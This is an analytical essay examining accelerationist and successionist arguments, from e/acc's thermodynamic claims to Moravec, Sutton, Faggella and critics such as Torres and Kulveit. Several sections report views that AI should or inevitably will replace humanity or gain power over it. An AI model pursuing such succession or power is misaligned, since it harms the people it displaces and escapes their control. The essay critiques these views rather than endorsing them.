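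### Bodies, forks and stars

Verdon and his co-author profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not care whether minds and living things are made of flesh. They contrast this with transhumanism, though Truthdig replies that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either. Some members of the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. Their practical reason is that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and they think consciousness will have to move into something other than living tissue to reach it. That may be right about travel between stars, but machines could make the journey without replacing the people on Earth.

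Verdon and his colleague also argue that if every species in our evolutionary tree had been scared of evolutionary forks from itself, human intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged. They are judging the forks as descendants who are glad to exist, and a species on the losing branch might judge differently. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread through Europe. Researchers still disagree about why, but if our ancestors were a cause, Neanderthals had good reason to fear that fork. Other forks did no harm to either side. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated millions of years ago, and both lines survive. People who fear AI are afraid of being displaced, and some forks being harmless does not show that this one will be.

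The two authors also predict that people will look back on attachment to the human form as we look back on geocentrism, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But geocentrism was a factual mistake that astronomers could refute by observation, and wanting human beings to survive isn't a mistake of that kind.

### England's bound

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who published his work on self-replication while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He derived a minimum for the entropy that a self-replicator must produce, and proposed a broader but less established hypothesis called dissipative adaptation.

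Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from outside. When a cup of tea cools, the total entropy of the tea and the room goes up. According to the second law of thermodynamics, that total does not fall on average. The law does not specify how fast entropy rises, so it does not by itself favour creatures that make it rise faster.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, starts from the fact that the motions of particles can in principle run backwards. One bacterium regularly becomes two, but two bacteria practically never become one bacterium and a meal. England proves that the more lopsided the odds between a process and its reverse, the more entropy the process must produce. In a short time, the chance that a replicator makes a copy is proportional to its copying rate, and the chance that the new copy reverts is proportional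 to its decay rate. Putting these into the general result gives

βΔq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where

- Δq is the average heat that the replicator releases into its surroundings in making one copy;
- β is 1 divided by the temperature of the surroundings, measured in units of energy, so that βΔq is the entropy the heat adds to them;
- Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the replicator's food and waste;
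- g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies;
- δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from;
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a replicator makes copies a thousand times faster than they revert. Then ln(g/δ) is about 6.9, so each replication must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. A replicator that produces 7 units per copy satisfies the inequality, and so does one that produces 50. The inequality sets a minimum for entropy production but gives no advantage to replicators that exceed it.

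England does draw one conclusion that sounds like e/acc. If two replicators are equally durable and have the same Δs, the one that gives off more heat has a higher maximum growth rate. But this is only a maximum, and a replicator can give off more heat without growing any faster. England adds that a replicator can also reduce the minimum heat needed for growth by being simpler or less durable. For example, he calculates a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole for a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that its minimum would be 16, so it could not copy itself at that speed through the same reaction. In this case the bound favours the less durable molecule, which does not support the idea that it favours minds.

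The bacterium *E. coli* also fits the e/acc story poorly. England estimated that it gives off less than six times the minimum heat, and he admired how little it wastes, telling MIT News in *How quickly can a bacterium grow* that it is "relatively close to the maximum efficiency." He also thought thermodynamics would allow the bacterium to grow much faster while giving off the same heat. The speed of its own chemistry probably limits its growth.

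Other physicists have taken the work seriously. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's central relation with different assumptions and judged that the analysis rests on credible physical principles. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general framework but denies that the bound applies to real growth and death. The objection concerns δ, which England defined as the rate at which copies turn back into their original ingredients. Kolchinsky proves that if copies did this one by one at a fixed rate, new ones would have to form spontaneously at least as fast as existing ones copied themselves, so they would hardly be replicators.

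Real organisms decay into waste instead of turning back into sugar and oxygen, and no general law connects a bacterium's chance of dying with the heat it gave off when it was made. When Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula anyway, the minimum is 7.6 units of entropy, while England's own figures imply that the cell produces about 330 billion. England's minimum was much closer to that total because he estimated the chance that every protein bond in a cell would break, which is not how bacteria die. If Kolchinsky is right, the inequality does not give a useful minimum for the entropy living things produce, let alone show that thermodynamics favors intelligent ones.

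A sounder link between energy and natural selection comes from *A thermodynamic threshold for Darwinian evolution* (2021), which models competing replicators and derives the condition s ≥ e^(−σ). The term s is the fraction by which the loser's fitness falls short of the winner's, and σ is the free energy that the winner dissipates per copy, in units set by the temperature. To eliminate a rival that is 1 per cent less fit, a replicator must dissipate at least 4.6 of these units. Selection between closely matched rivals therefore requires energy, but the threshold is again only a minimum, and dissipating more does not make the winner more intelligent.

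### Dissipative adaptation

The first premise depends more on dissipative adaptation than on the bound. England and his colleagues presented dissipative adaptation in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post about e/acc's physics, identifies as the paper Verdon cites. When a changing outside force keeps pushing a crowd of particles, a group of them occasionally absorbs enough energy to get over a barrier into a new arrangement, then loses the energy as heat. Without that energy, the group cannot easily get back. Over time, the particles may collect in arrangements that they reached by absorbing and shedding a lot of energy, which makes them look as if they had adapted to the force.

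England and his colleagues called this a general hypothesis and wrote about test cases for it. Verdon and his co-author treat it as settled, and they also misread the exponential. In the underlying equations, the exponential compares the likelihood of a process with that of its reverse. A glass is vastly more likely to shatter than its pieces are to reassemble, but that does not mean a glass on a shelf is likely to shatter. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) likewise says that, in England's theory, paths that absorb work are favoured over the same paths run backwards, but not necessarily over "completely different routes" from the same starting point. It also calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". *The world beyond physics* (2022) calls England's picture very elegant but leaves open whether real organisms behave that way.

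Some researchers defend a stronger principle that would suit e/acc better. *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) argues that systems tend toward maximum energy dissipation, and that living pathways emerge because they use free energy more effectively than simpler chemistry does. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) is sympathetic to such a principle but argues that anyone who states it must specify which entropy they mean. In its model, an energy source feeds a self-organising structure. The structure's own dissipation peaks when total dissipation is at half its possible maximum, but evolution continues toward that maximum. In an ordinary electric circuit, most of the power would by then be heating the source. A civilisation that obeyed this law would end up using less energy itself while more was wasted elsewhere.

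Even if the universe favoured dissipation, it would not follow that it favours intelligence. Burning all the world's oil in one enormous bonfire would turn free energy into entropy faster than using it slowly to run computers. Verdon and his colleague hide this difficulty by changing a word. In their early points, successful systems convert free energy into entropy, but when they reach the will of the universe, civilisations convert it into "utility". A thermometer can help measure entropy production, but no physical instrument measures utility, and England's equations contain no term for it.

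England's work does not support the word "will" either. He writes in the preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) that physicists cannot attribute more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to the atoms in the sugar it eats. Truthdig points out that England, unlike Verdon, does not extend his theory to economics. The publisher of his later book, *Every Life Is on Fire*, describes England, who is also an ordained rabbi, as asking "how, if at all, science helps us find purpose", which is much more cautious than deriving a purpose from the second law.

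The second law of thermodynamics also gives no reason to accelerate. Everything people do obeys it, including writing regulations and closing data centres, so slowing AI down cannot defy it. A reader commenting on Verdon's post objected that, by the same reasoning, a doctor could refuse to treat a patient's cancer because her body will feed the soil. Truthdig likewise objects to inferring what ought to happen from what does happen.

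### Fisher's theorem and the case for competition

Verdon and his co-author have a second scientific argument, for free markets and against central control. It relies on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They conclude that a civilisation should protect variety to stay adaptable, and that regulators reduce variety.

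To illustrate the theorem, suppose a population contains equal numbers of two asexual types, and fitness is the average number of offspring per individual. One type has fitness 1.0 and the other 1.2, so the mean is 1.1. Each type differs from the mean by 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After one generation, the fitter type makes up 1.2/2.2 of the population, about 54.5 per cent, and the mean has risen to about 1.109. The gain of about 0.009 equals the variance divided by the original mean, 0.01/1.1, in agreement with the theorem.

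Intelligence plays no part in this calculation, and the fitter type could be a tapeworm that has lost its gut. The gains also shrink, because selection removes the differences it acts on. After 25 generations, about 99 per cent of the population belongs to the fitter type, and mean fitness has almost reached its limit of 1.2. Further gains require new variation, such as from mutation, and the theorem does not guarantee that any will arise or be useful.

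Variance is not valuable in itself either. If the weaker type's fitness falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the mean falls to 1.0 and the variance rises to 0.04, so the population improves more than four times as fast. After a generation its mean is 1.04, still well below the 1.109 of the less varied population. Similarly, a government could increase the variance among hospitals by licensing some terrible ones. Average quality would rise quickly as they closed, but patients would have been better off if they had never opened.

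The two authors have better arguments for decentralisation that do not rely on Fisher. Officials see only part of what is happening, information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and a mistake at the top spreads everywhere. These are good reasons to let many firms try different things when a failed experiment harms few people and others can learn from it. They are much weaker when one firm's failure could harm everybody, because trying more things then makes a fatal experiment more likely. Verdon would deny that AI carries such a risk, but he would need evidence about AI to support this, which population genetics cannot provide.

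O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, consider faith in markets the most worrying part of e/acc. They complain that its supporters want to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. This is a weak objection, since courts are even older. Their argument that people who train AI in an economy devoted to endless growth may teach it to pursue growth at humanity's expense is more convincing.

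### Would unconscious machines lose?

Anyone who hopes that machines will carry on what matters about humanity has to worry that the machines may feel nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Truthdig, counts the replacement of biological intelligence by machines without consciousness as one kind of existential catastrophe. Verdon and his colleague dismiss the worry in a sentence, saying there is no need to fear "zombie" forms of higher intelligence because they will be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones.

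In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but has no experience. It could not be at a disadvantage, because customers, rivals and predators would respond to it just as they would to its conscious twin. If consciousness took extra energy without changing behaviour, the zombie would have a slight advantage.

Perhaps Verdon means something looser, a machine that is less capable because it lacks consciousness. Evolution offers some support for the idea that this lack could be a disadvantage. Consciousness appears to have lasted a long time in animals, which would be surprising if it did nothing for them. But what is useful to a brain made of neurons may be unnecessary in a machine. A pocket calculator presumably experiences nothing, yet it does long division faster than a person, who has to concentrate. To show that unconscious machines will lose, Verdon would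 have to name something important that none of them can do. He and his co-author only assume that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold of scale and complexity.

Their wish to rule out zombies matters because Verdon says elsewhere that the aim is "to spread the light of consciousness to the stars". If a civilisation of unconscious machines captured more energy than a conscious one, it would stand higher on the Kardashev scale and follow the supposed will of the universe more closely, but it would be a disaster by Verdon's other standard, the spread of consciousness. His claim about zombies lets him avoid choosing between the two standards, and he has given almost no evidence for it.

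### Andreessen's machine serves people

In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to *Effective obfuscation*, a critical essay from Citation Needed, the manifesto champions the "techno-capital machine", which Andreessen expects to carry civilisation along an "upward spiral" if nobody restrains it. He credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Land and lists him among the manifesto's patron saints. But he doesn't adopt Land's philosophy, in which the machine uses people. Andreessen describes a machine that serves them, as in the line that Lê quoted against him.

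Andreessen's argument for speed is also about human beings. Citation Needed reports that he regards people who slow AI down as no better than murderers, because they delay inventions that might save lives. This suggests he cares whether the inhabitants of the future are human. The argument is one-sided, since releasing a dangerous machine early can also kill people, and Andreessen has to show that delay would kill more. He thinks the danger is slight, and has written elsewhere that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it".

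The founders have also made some reassuring statements. Bayeslord, a second pseudonymous founder, said that e/acc supports work on aligning AI with human welfare, which he called reliability engineering. When Grimes warned them in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out", she was objecting partly to how they expressed themselves. In an interview that year, Verdon said that effective altruists and accelerationists both care about "civilization and the benefit of all". He has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at or near zero. Many accelerationists add that a thousand good AI systems could contain any one that turned out to be dangerous.

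Verdon offers the reassurance that e/acc aims to minimise "existential risk to life itself, as a whole", but Truthdig reports that he thinks future life may be entirely technological. Life in this broad sense would survive even if machines displaced every human being and settled the galaxy, so someone could fully accept his aim and still have reason to fear for future generations of humans.

The human-centred version seems to have become the movement's public face. In 2026, O'Neill and colleagues described e/acc as a programme for solving global problems through fast, unconstrained technology. They listed among its premises that growth produces everything good and that human wants are infinite. They also mentioned a feedback loop between intelligence and energy use that would drive both to infinity, so some of the cosmic ambition remains. They did not mention replacing humans in their summary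 of the arguments. They added that accelerationist ideology is influencing how companies develop AI.

### The two wings on the four questions

The posthumanist wing, led by Verdon, expects non-biological intelligence to surpass humanity and spread through space. He does not say that biological humans must die out, but he makes no provision for them. He considers their successors superior because they would be more intelligent and could capture more energy, and he assumes that consciousness will accompany these abilities. He wants people to hasten the change. He also expects something human to continue, since civilisation, knowledge and consciousness would pass to the machines even if no human bodies survived.

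Andreessen and the human-centred wing want to hasten technology because they expect AI to help people, not replace them. They judge the future by what it does for human beings, such as saving lives and making people richer, and they do not rank a successor above us. Continuity is hardly an issue for them, because they expect humans to be there to enjoy the results. If the machine stopped benefiting people, Andreessen's standard would give him a reason to slow it down, but Verdon's standard, the will of the universe, would not.

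## Advocates of AI as humanity's successor

Successionists think that AI should or may take humanity's place, while accelerationism concerns how fast technology should change and whether anyone should control it. Verdon holds both views. Andreessen is an accelerationist but not a successionist, because he wants speed but expects people to remain the beneficiaries. Someone could also be a successionist without being an accelerationist, hoping that machines will eventually replace humanity but wanting to spend two centuries making sure that they are the right ones.

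Successionists also differ over how far machines should replace humanity. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing control to AIs that take moral arguments seriously, because such AIs will probably be more virtuous than people and make better decisions. Someone who agrees could still expect billions of humans to live on under AI rule. Other successionists would accept a future without humans.

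### Moravec's mind children

Land took his comparison between humans and clay crystals from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec's best-known image, of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, is warmer. He presented it in *Mind Children* (1988), and in *Robot* (1999) he called the machines "children of our minds" that would learn our skills and share our goals and values.

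Between the two books, he gave a talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), on how the inheritance might happen. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the work of the human retina, and about ten thousand times as many to match the whole brain. He expected computers to reach that level within fifty years, after four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The first, from 2000, would have the brainpower of a reptile and would move around and handle objects. The second would learn from reward and punishment, and the third would rehearse actions in simulation before trying them. The fourth, in the 2030s, would reason like people. The early part of this timetable has failed, since no household in 2010 had a robot that could clean the rooms, weed the lawn and cook.

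Moravec expected robots to take people's jobs, and voters to respond by taxing robot companies to pay everyone a pension. The retirement age would fall until people were retired from birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". People would keep control of the Earth because only they could vote, and because engineers would build the law into the machines and make them enjoy obeying it. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligent machine would have to give up their legal status as a human, accept a severance payment and leave the planet. In space these former humans would meet companies that had lost their owners. Moravec called both kinds "Exes" and expected them to trade improvements until their different origins hardly showed.

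Retired humans would be less secure than Moravec makes it sound. He says that an entity in space that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and that this may be the usual fate of humans who stay too long on Earth before leaving. He thinks the Exes will mostly treat one another decently, because beings who live for ever and remember everyone they have dealt with would be harmed by a reputation for cheating. But reputation protects those who have something to trade, and retired humans would have very little that a planet-sized mind could want. Moravec suggests that companies on Earth might organise a planetary defence, but he also expects space to develop faster than Earth, so the defenders would grow weaker relative to the Exes every year.

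He nevertheless said, as quoted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, that the robots would no more mean our extinction than "a new generation of children" means the extinction of the adults before them. This is a strange reassurance, since the adults all die, though usually not because of their children. Children also share their parents' nature without anyone having to arrange it. Even a badly raised child feels hunger, fear and, usually, affection. But a machine will share our goals only if engineers manage to give it those goals, and Moravec's comparison assumes they will succeed.

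### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He defended AI succession in a talk in 2023. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was inevitable, and gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
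2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton's premise about disagreement is true, but people can restrain a technology without sharing a point of view. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrain because it is more profitable and easier to hide, but Sutton's argument holds only if restraint is impossible.

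Given enough time, researchers will probably understand intelligence, since brains are physical objects that they can study. There is no good reason to think the human brain is the cleverest possible arrangement of matter. Patel mentioned the Go program AlphaGo, which could beat any human player, and its successor AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. But whether researchers go on to build superintelligence depends partly on whether anybody stops them, and so on how much harder the lack of a world government makes it to stop them.

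The claim that intelligence brings power is the most doubtful of the four. In its favor, humans dominate gorillas because of what human brains can do, and a very intelligent machine with its own goals would have a reason to gather resources, since they help with almost any goal. But the most intelligent people seldom rule. For example, politicians decided whether to drop the atom bomb that physicists had designed. Moravec thought people could keep superintelligent companies obedient by designing their motives. If he was right, intelligence does not determine who has power. Sutton may disagree, but he gave Patel no argument against this possibility.

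Sutton's prediction could also come true without machines replacing people. He predicts succession to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", so he would be right if people with brain implants were running the world in 2200.

He is careful to say that succession could turn out well or badly. He is less careful in the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, where he writes that one can see AI as a major stage that the universe was bound to reach, and that people should then embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability does not justify pride. Death is also inevitable, and facing it may take courage, but hardly anyone is proud of dying or thinks they should die sooner because it is inevitable.

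Sutton has other reasons for pride. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He also asks Patel's listeners to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. He calls plants, animals and humans replicators because they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it in more ways and at different speeds.

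By this definition, today's AI has hardly entered the age of design. Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, but they do not choose the billions of numbers that result, and they often cannot explain why the network gives a particular answer. They can copy the network perfectly without understanding it, which fits Sutton's description of a replicator. He may be right about later machines, but the sequence of stages would still not show that each is better than the last, just as stars are not better than dust because they formed later.

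The physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar sequence without celebrating it. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0* he classifies living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, depends on evolution to change its body and behaviour, and can't change either much within its lifetime. Life 2.0, such as a human being, can redesign its "software" by learning a language or a trade, but evolution still supplies most of its "hardware". Life 3.0 could redesign both. Because the stages are numbered like software versions, each sounds like an improvement on the last, but Tegmark does not use the classification to recommend moving to the next stage. He helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

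### Offspring, strangers and consent

Sutton told Patel that we can choose to see the machines as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship is not enough. He said that the Nazis were human, and that people would be right to worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He wanted machines to have something like integrity, so that they would be honest and refuse to do harm.

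Sutton replied by asking whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. He also said that most people have little influence over the future, that the world today is "pretty bad", and that humans should not feel entitled to have things their way because they were here first. He considers it aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way one wants. This last objection applies at least as well to successionists, because a laboratory that builds AI to rule the Earth imposes its preferred future on several billion people, most of whom have never heard of the laboratory.

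Sutton then added that change should be voluntary, which is his most attractive claim on the subject and the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Someone who refuses a brain implant would still have to live in a world where machines own the farmland and the power stations, and if succession is inevitable, refusing won't prevent it. Sutton could require that machines leave her enough to live on, but under his fourth premise she would have no way to enforce that.

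### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, founder of the AI market research company Emerj, wants people to decide what kind of successor would deserve the future before anyone builds it. The philosopher Émile Torres, an opponent, quotes his definition in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025): a worthy successor is a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" it, instead of humanity, to govern and determine the future path of life. It would have more intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all humans combined. Faggella thinks creating such a being is ultimately the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

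He looks especially for consciousness and for what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing new powers and kinds of experience. In a speech reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience forms of bliss that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

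This is a higher standard than Verdon's. Verdon assumed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be conscious, while Faggella allows that a powerful machine could lack consciousness. By his measure, a company that rushed such a machine into the world might put out the flame altogether, which is a strong reason to go slowly. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, partly because a program trained on human writing can describe grief well whether or not it feels any.

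Faggella therefore wants governments and the public to decide what they are aiming for before companies race to build AGI. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on governance that includes *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, an interview with the technology critic Aza Raskin. London Futurists describes a conversation about whether, and under what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers. Faggella is vaguer about nearer-term questions. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he thinks there should be the right amount of AI regulation.

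Faggella's definition depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, but it does not say whose preference counts. He might prefer the machine while his neighbour does not. If everyone has to agree, the handover will probably never take place. If a few enthusiasts are enough, a machine they consider worthy could still be a conqueror to everyone else. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A conscious machine would presumably be valuable to itself too, so her point does not prove that humans should prevail. But it does mean that people who object to being replaced have a real interest at stake, and are not just failing to take the point of view of the universe.

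### Page, Musk and the New York symposium

Vox reports that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Torres attributes to Page the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. The wording is from Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue and summarised Page's side in *Life 3.0*. The story is good evidence that Page once defended succession with some passion, but little can be inferred from it about what he believes now or what Google's engineers are trying to do.

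In his best-known remark on the subject, Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that it was unfortunately becoming more probable that they were. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. Musk was expressing a fear that humanity would play this role, though the remark is easy to misread as a wish.

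Samuel attended the invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 where Faggella gave his speech about the torch. She agreed to name only the keynote speakers among the people she quoted. The attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and members of think tanks that advise the US government on AI. The audience applauded Faggella loudly. Afterwards a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, although only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in it.

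Vox concludes that this "is not a fringe view" and that it is becoming highly influential. The report shows that some people in important positions hold the view and will say so over drinks, but it cannot show how many. The organiser chose the guests, some of them were transhumanists who wanted to keep a version of humanity going, and at least one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. An employee's attendance also doesn't show what their company intends. Faggella told Carson that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which, if true, would make the view very rare.

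Other reports have similar limits. Torres cites an earlier symposium in a San Francisco mansion, but the claim that researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended comes from its host, Faggella. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, but he has not counted them. To measure how common the view is, someone would have to survey a random sample of AI researchers and distinguish those who expect succession from those who want it. Even a few people with this view could matter a great deal if they ran a leading laboratory.

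### Does the label hide a wider wish?

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres argues that reporters have focused on too small a group and that the label makes one faction look like the whole. Many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species. They want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, whereas successionists would build new minds from scratch and let them displace us "like an invasive species". Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is best.

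An obvious reply, which Torres partly anticipates, is that enhancement differs from replacement. Someone who gradually replaces parts of his brain has chosen the procedure and hopes to survive it, while someone whom machines push off his land has had no choice. Torres admits that a person could want to create posthumans and have ordinary humans survive alongside them, and calls this the coexistence view. Torres considers it totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

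That danger is real, as Moravec's humans who stay too long on Earth illustrate, but it is a prediction about how posthumans would behave. Someone who wants enhancement and coexistence may be naive about the danger without wishing for anybody's extinction. Torres names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has spoken of merging with machines, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Torres had earlier included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, because he said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to bring about superintelligences who care about each other. A label that covers both Yudkowsky and Faggella may describe what they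 value in the very long run, but it doesn't indicate what either would do about AI this year.

Torres makes a stronger argument about the phrase "human extinction". They distinguish terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successor. People who count posthumans as human can sincerely say they oppose human extinction while meaning only the final kind. The philosopher Derek Shiller avoids this ambiguity by arguing openly for ending our species so that its resources can support artificial creatures with better lives.

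### Does successionism ease the conscience?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit examines why the idea spreads, leaving aside whether it is true. He argues that most people who build advanced AI know humans may be unable to control minds much more powerful than their own, but build it anyway. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Believing that replacing humanity is noble, or at least inevitable, relieves the discomfort by letting builders see themselves as parents of the next form of life and continue their work.

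In Kulveit's account, this story can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it. People combine existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the extension of moral concern to new groups, and faith in progress, and they repeat the combinations that relieve the most discomfort. He expects the pressure to be greatest among those closest to AGI, both in time and socially.

A reader who replied to the post called it bad form to psychologise one's opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. As with Land's human security system, explaining where a belief comes from does not refute it, and an engineer who adopts successionism to ease his guilt could still be right. But if, as Kulveit's explanation suggests, AI researchers would find the idea attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that some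 of them believe it is poor evidence for it.

There are also reasons to doubt that relief explains much. Kulveit grants that builders can comfort themselves in other ways, such as by thinking that the risk is small or that it is better for good people to develop AGI first. Those beliefs are more socially acceptable, so he needs another reason why anyone would choose successionism instead. Successionism also has sympathisers who do not build AI. The Trajectory describes the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, as believing that humanity is "just a stepping stone" to a new form of intelligence. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining the spread of the idea among builders, but nobody has measured whether it is more common among them.

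He answers successionists directly in an appendix, where he accuses them of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting on the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. The first claim does not support the second. A wiser humanity might decide after long reflection to hand over to machines it understood, whereas in a commercial race control would pass to whichever machines came first. This objection damages the position of Sutton, who gives people little means of choosing between successors, but Faggella could accept nearly all of it.

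### What the successionists answer

Moravec and Sutton both predict that something will surpass biological humanity, but Sutton allows that the successors may be augmented people, and Moravec expects ordinary humans to live in retirement for at least a while. Faggella treats succession as a goal, which people could fail to achieve by building the wrong machine.

Faggella thinks a worthy successor must surpass humanity in moral value as well as ability, so greater intelligence alone would not be enough. Moravec judges successors by their intelligence, speed of improvement and variety of minds. Sutton admires designed intelligence because its makers can understand and change it, but he does not promise that the result will be good.

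Sutton, Moravec and Faggella all welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. Sutton wants people to embrace it and opposes central control of AI that is motivated by fear. Moravec would keep dangerous artificial minds off the Earth and let them grow freely in space. Faggella wants to delay building a successor until people know what they are trying to make, so he supports succession but is not an accelerationist.

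The advocates disagree most about what would continue after AI succeeds humanity. Moravec expects the machines to inherit human skills and values, and some of the future beings he calls Exes would once have been people. Sutton leaves people to decide whether to count the machines as family. Faggella cares most that consciousness survives and grows, which a successor could achieve without remembering anything about human beings.

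## Left and rationalist accelerationism: the human as something to be revised

In 2010 Ray Brassier, Mark Fisher, Benjamin Noys, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams spoke at a one-day symposium at Goldsmiths in London. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021) calls it the first public event to discuss accelerationism. Some of the speakers had learned much from Land, but over the next few years they developed versions of the idea that did not discard humanity. Williams and Srnicek wanted people to take collective control of technology. Brassier and the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani argued that what matters about human beings is their ability to answer to reasons. In an interview for Fillip's *Speed Trials*, Williams singles out Brassier and Negarestani's work as a coherent part of recent philosophy that seemed to lead somewhere new.

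The online scene where these writers debated Land's followers has "dried up completely", according to Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023). The arguments are still worthwhile because they are the most careful attempt to separate accelerationism from the replacement of humanity.

### Speed and acceleration

Williams and Srnicek (2013) begin the *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* with climate breakdown, which they say threatens the survival of the present human population. They want to save that population. They object that capitalism has put technology to narrow uses. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, but work has instead spread into the rest of life. Williams and Srnicek propose to keep the infrastructure capitalism has built and use it for common ends.

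They credit Land with seeing how forcefully capitalism drives technology, but say that he "confuses speed with acceleration". Speed, for them, means moving faster under fixed rules, such as the rule that investments must make a profit. Acceleration includes the ability to change direction. A drug industry that halved the time it took to develop a medicine, but still neglected the diseases of people who cannot pay, would have gained only speed. In e-flux, Williams connects this distinction to freedom, saying that Land wants negative freedom for capital, meaning freedom from interference, but ignores positive freedom, the ability to set a course and follow it.

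Williams and Srnicek want people to be able to override capitalism's rule that investments must be profitable. Land could answer that a long-range runaway process redesigns itself, so its rules do change. Capitalism has changed its products, firms and laws, but not this rule.

Williams also reports a weaker, technical objection by Negarestani. Land's future depends on computation, and digital computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements. In a system such as the weather, a tiny rounding error can grow until the forecast is useless. Negarestani concludes that a process built on computation cannot produce the runaway Land describes. But this shows only that computers can't predict some things exactly. Brains can't either, and a machine doesn't need perfect forecasts to outdo people.

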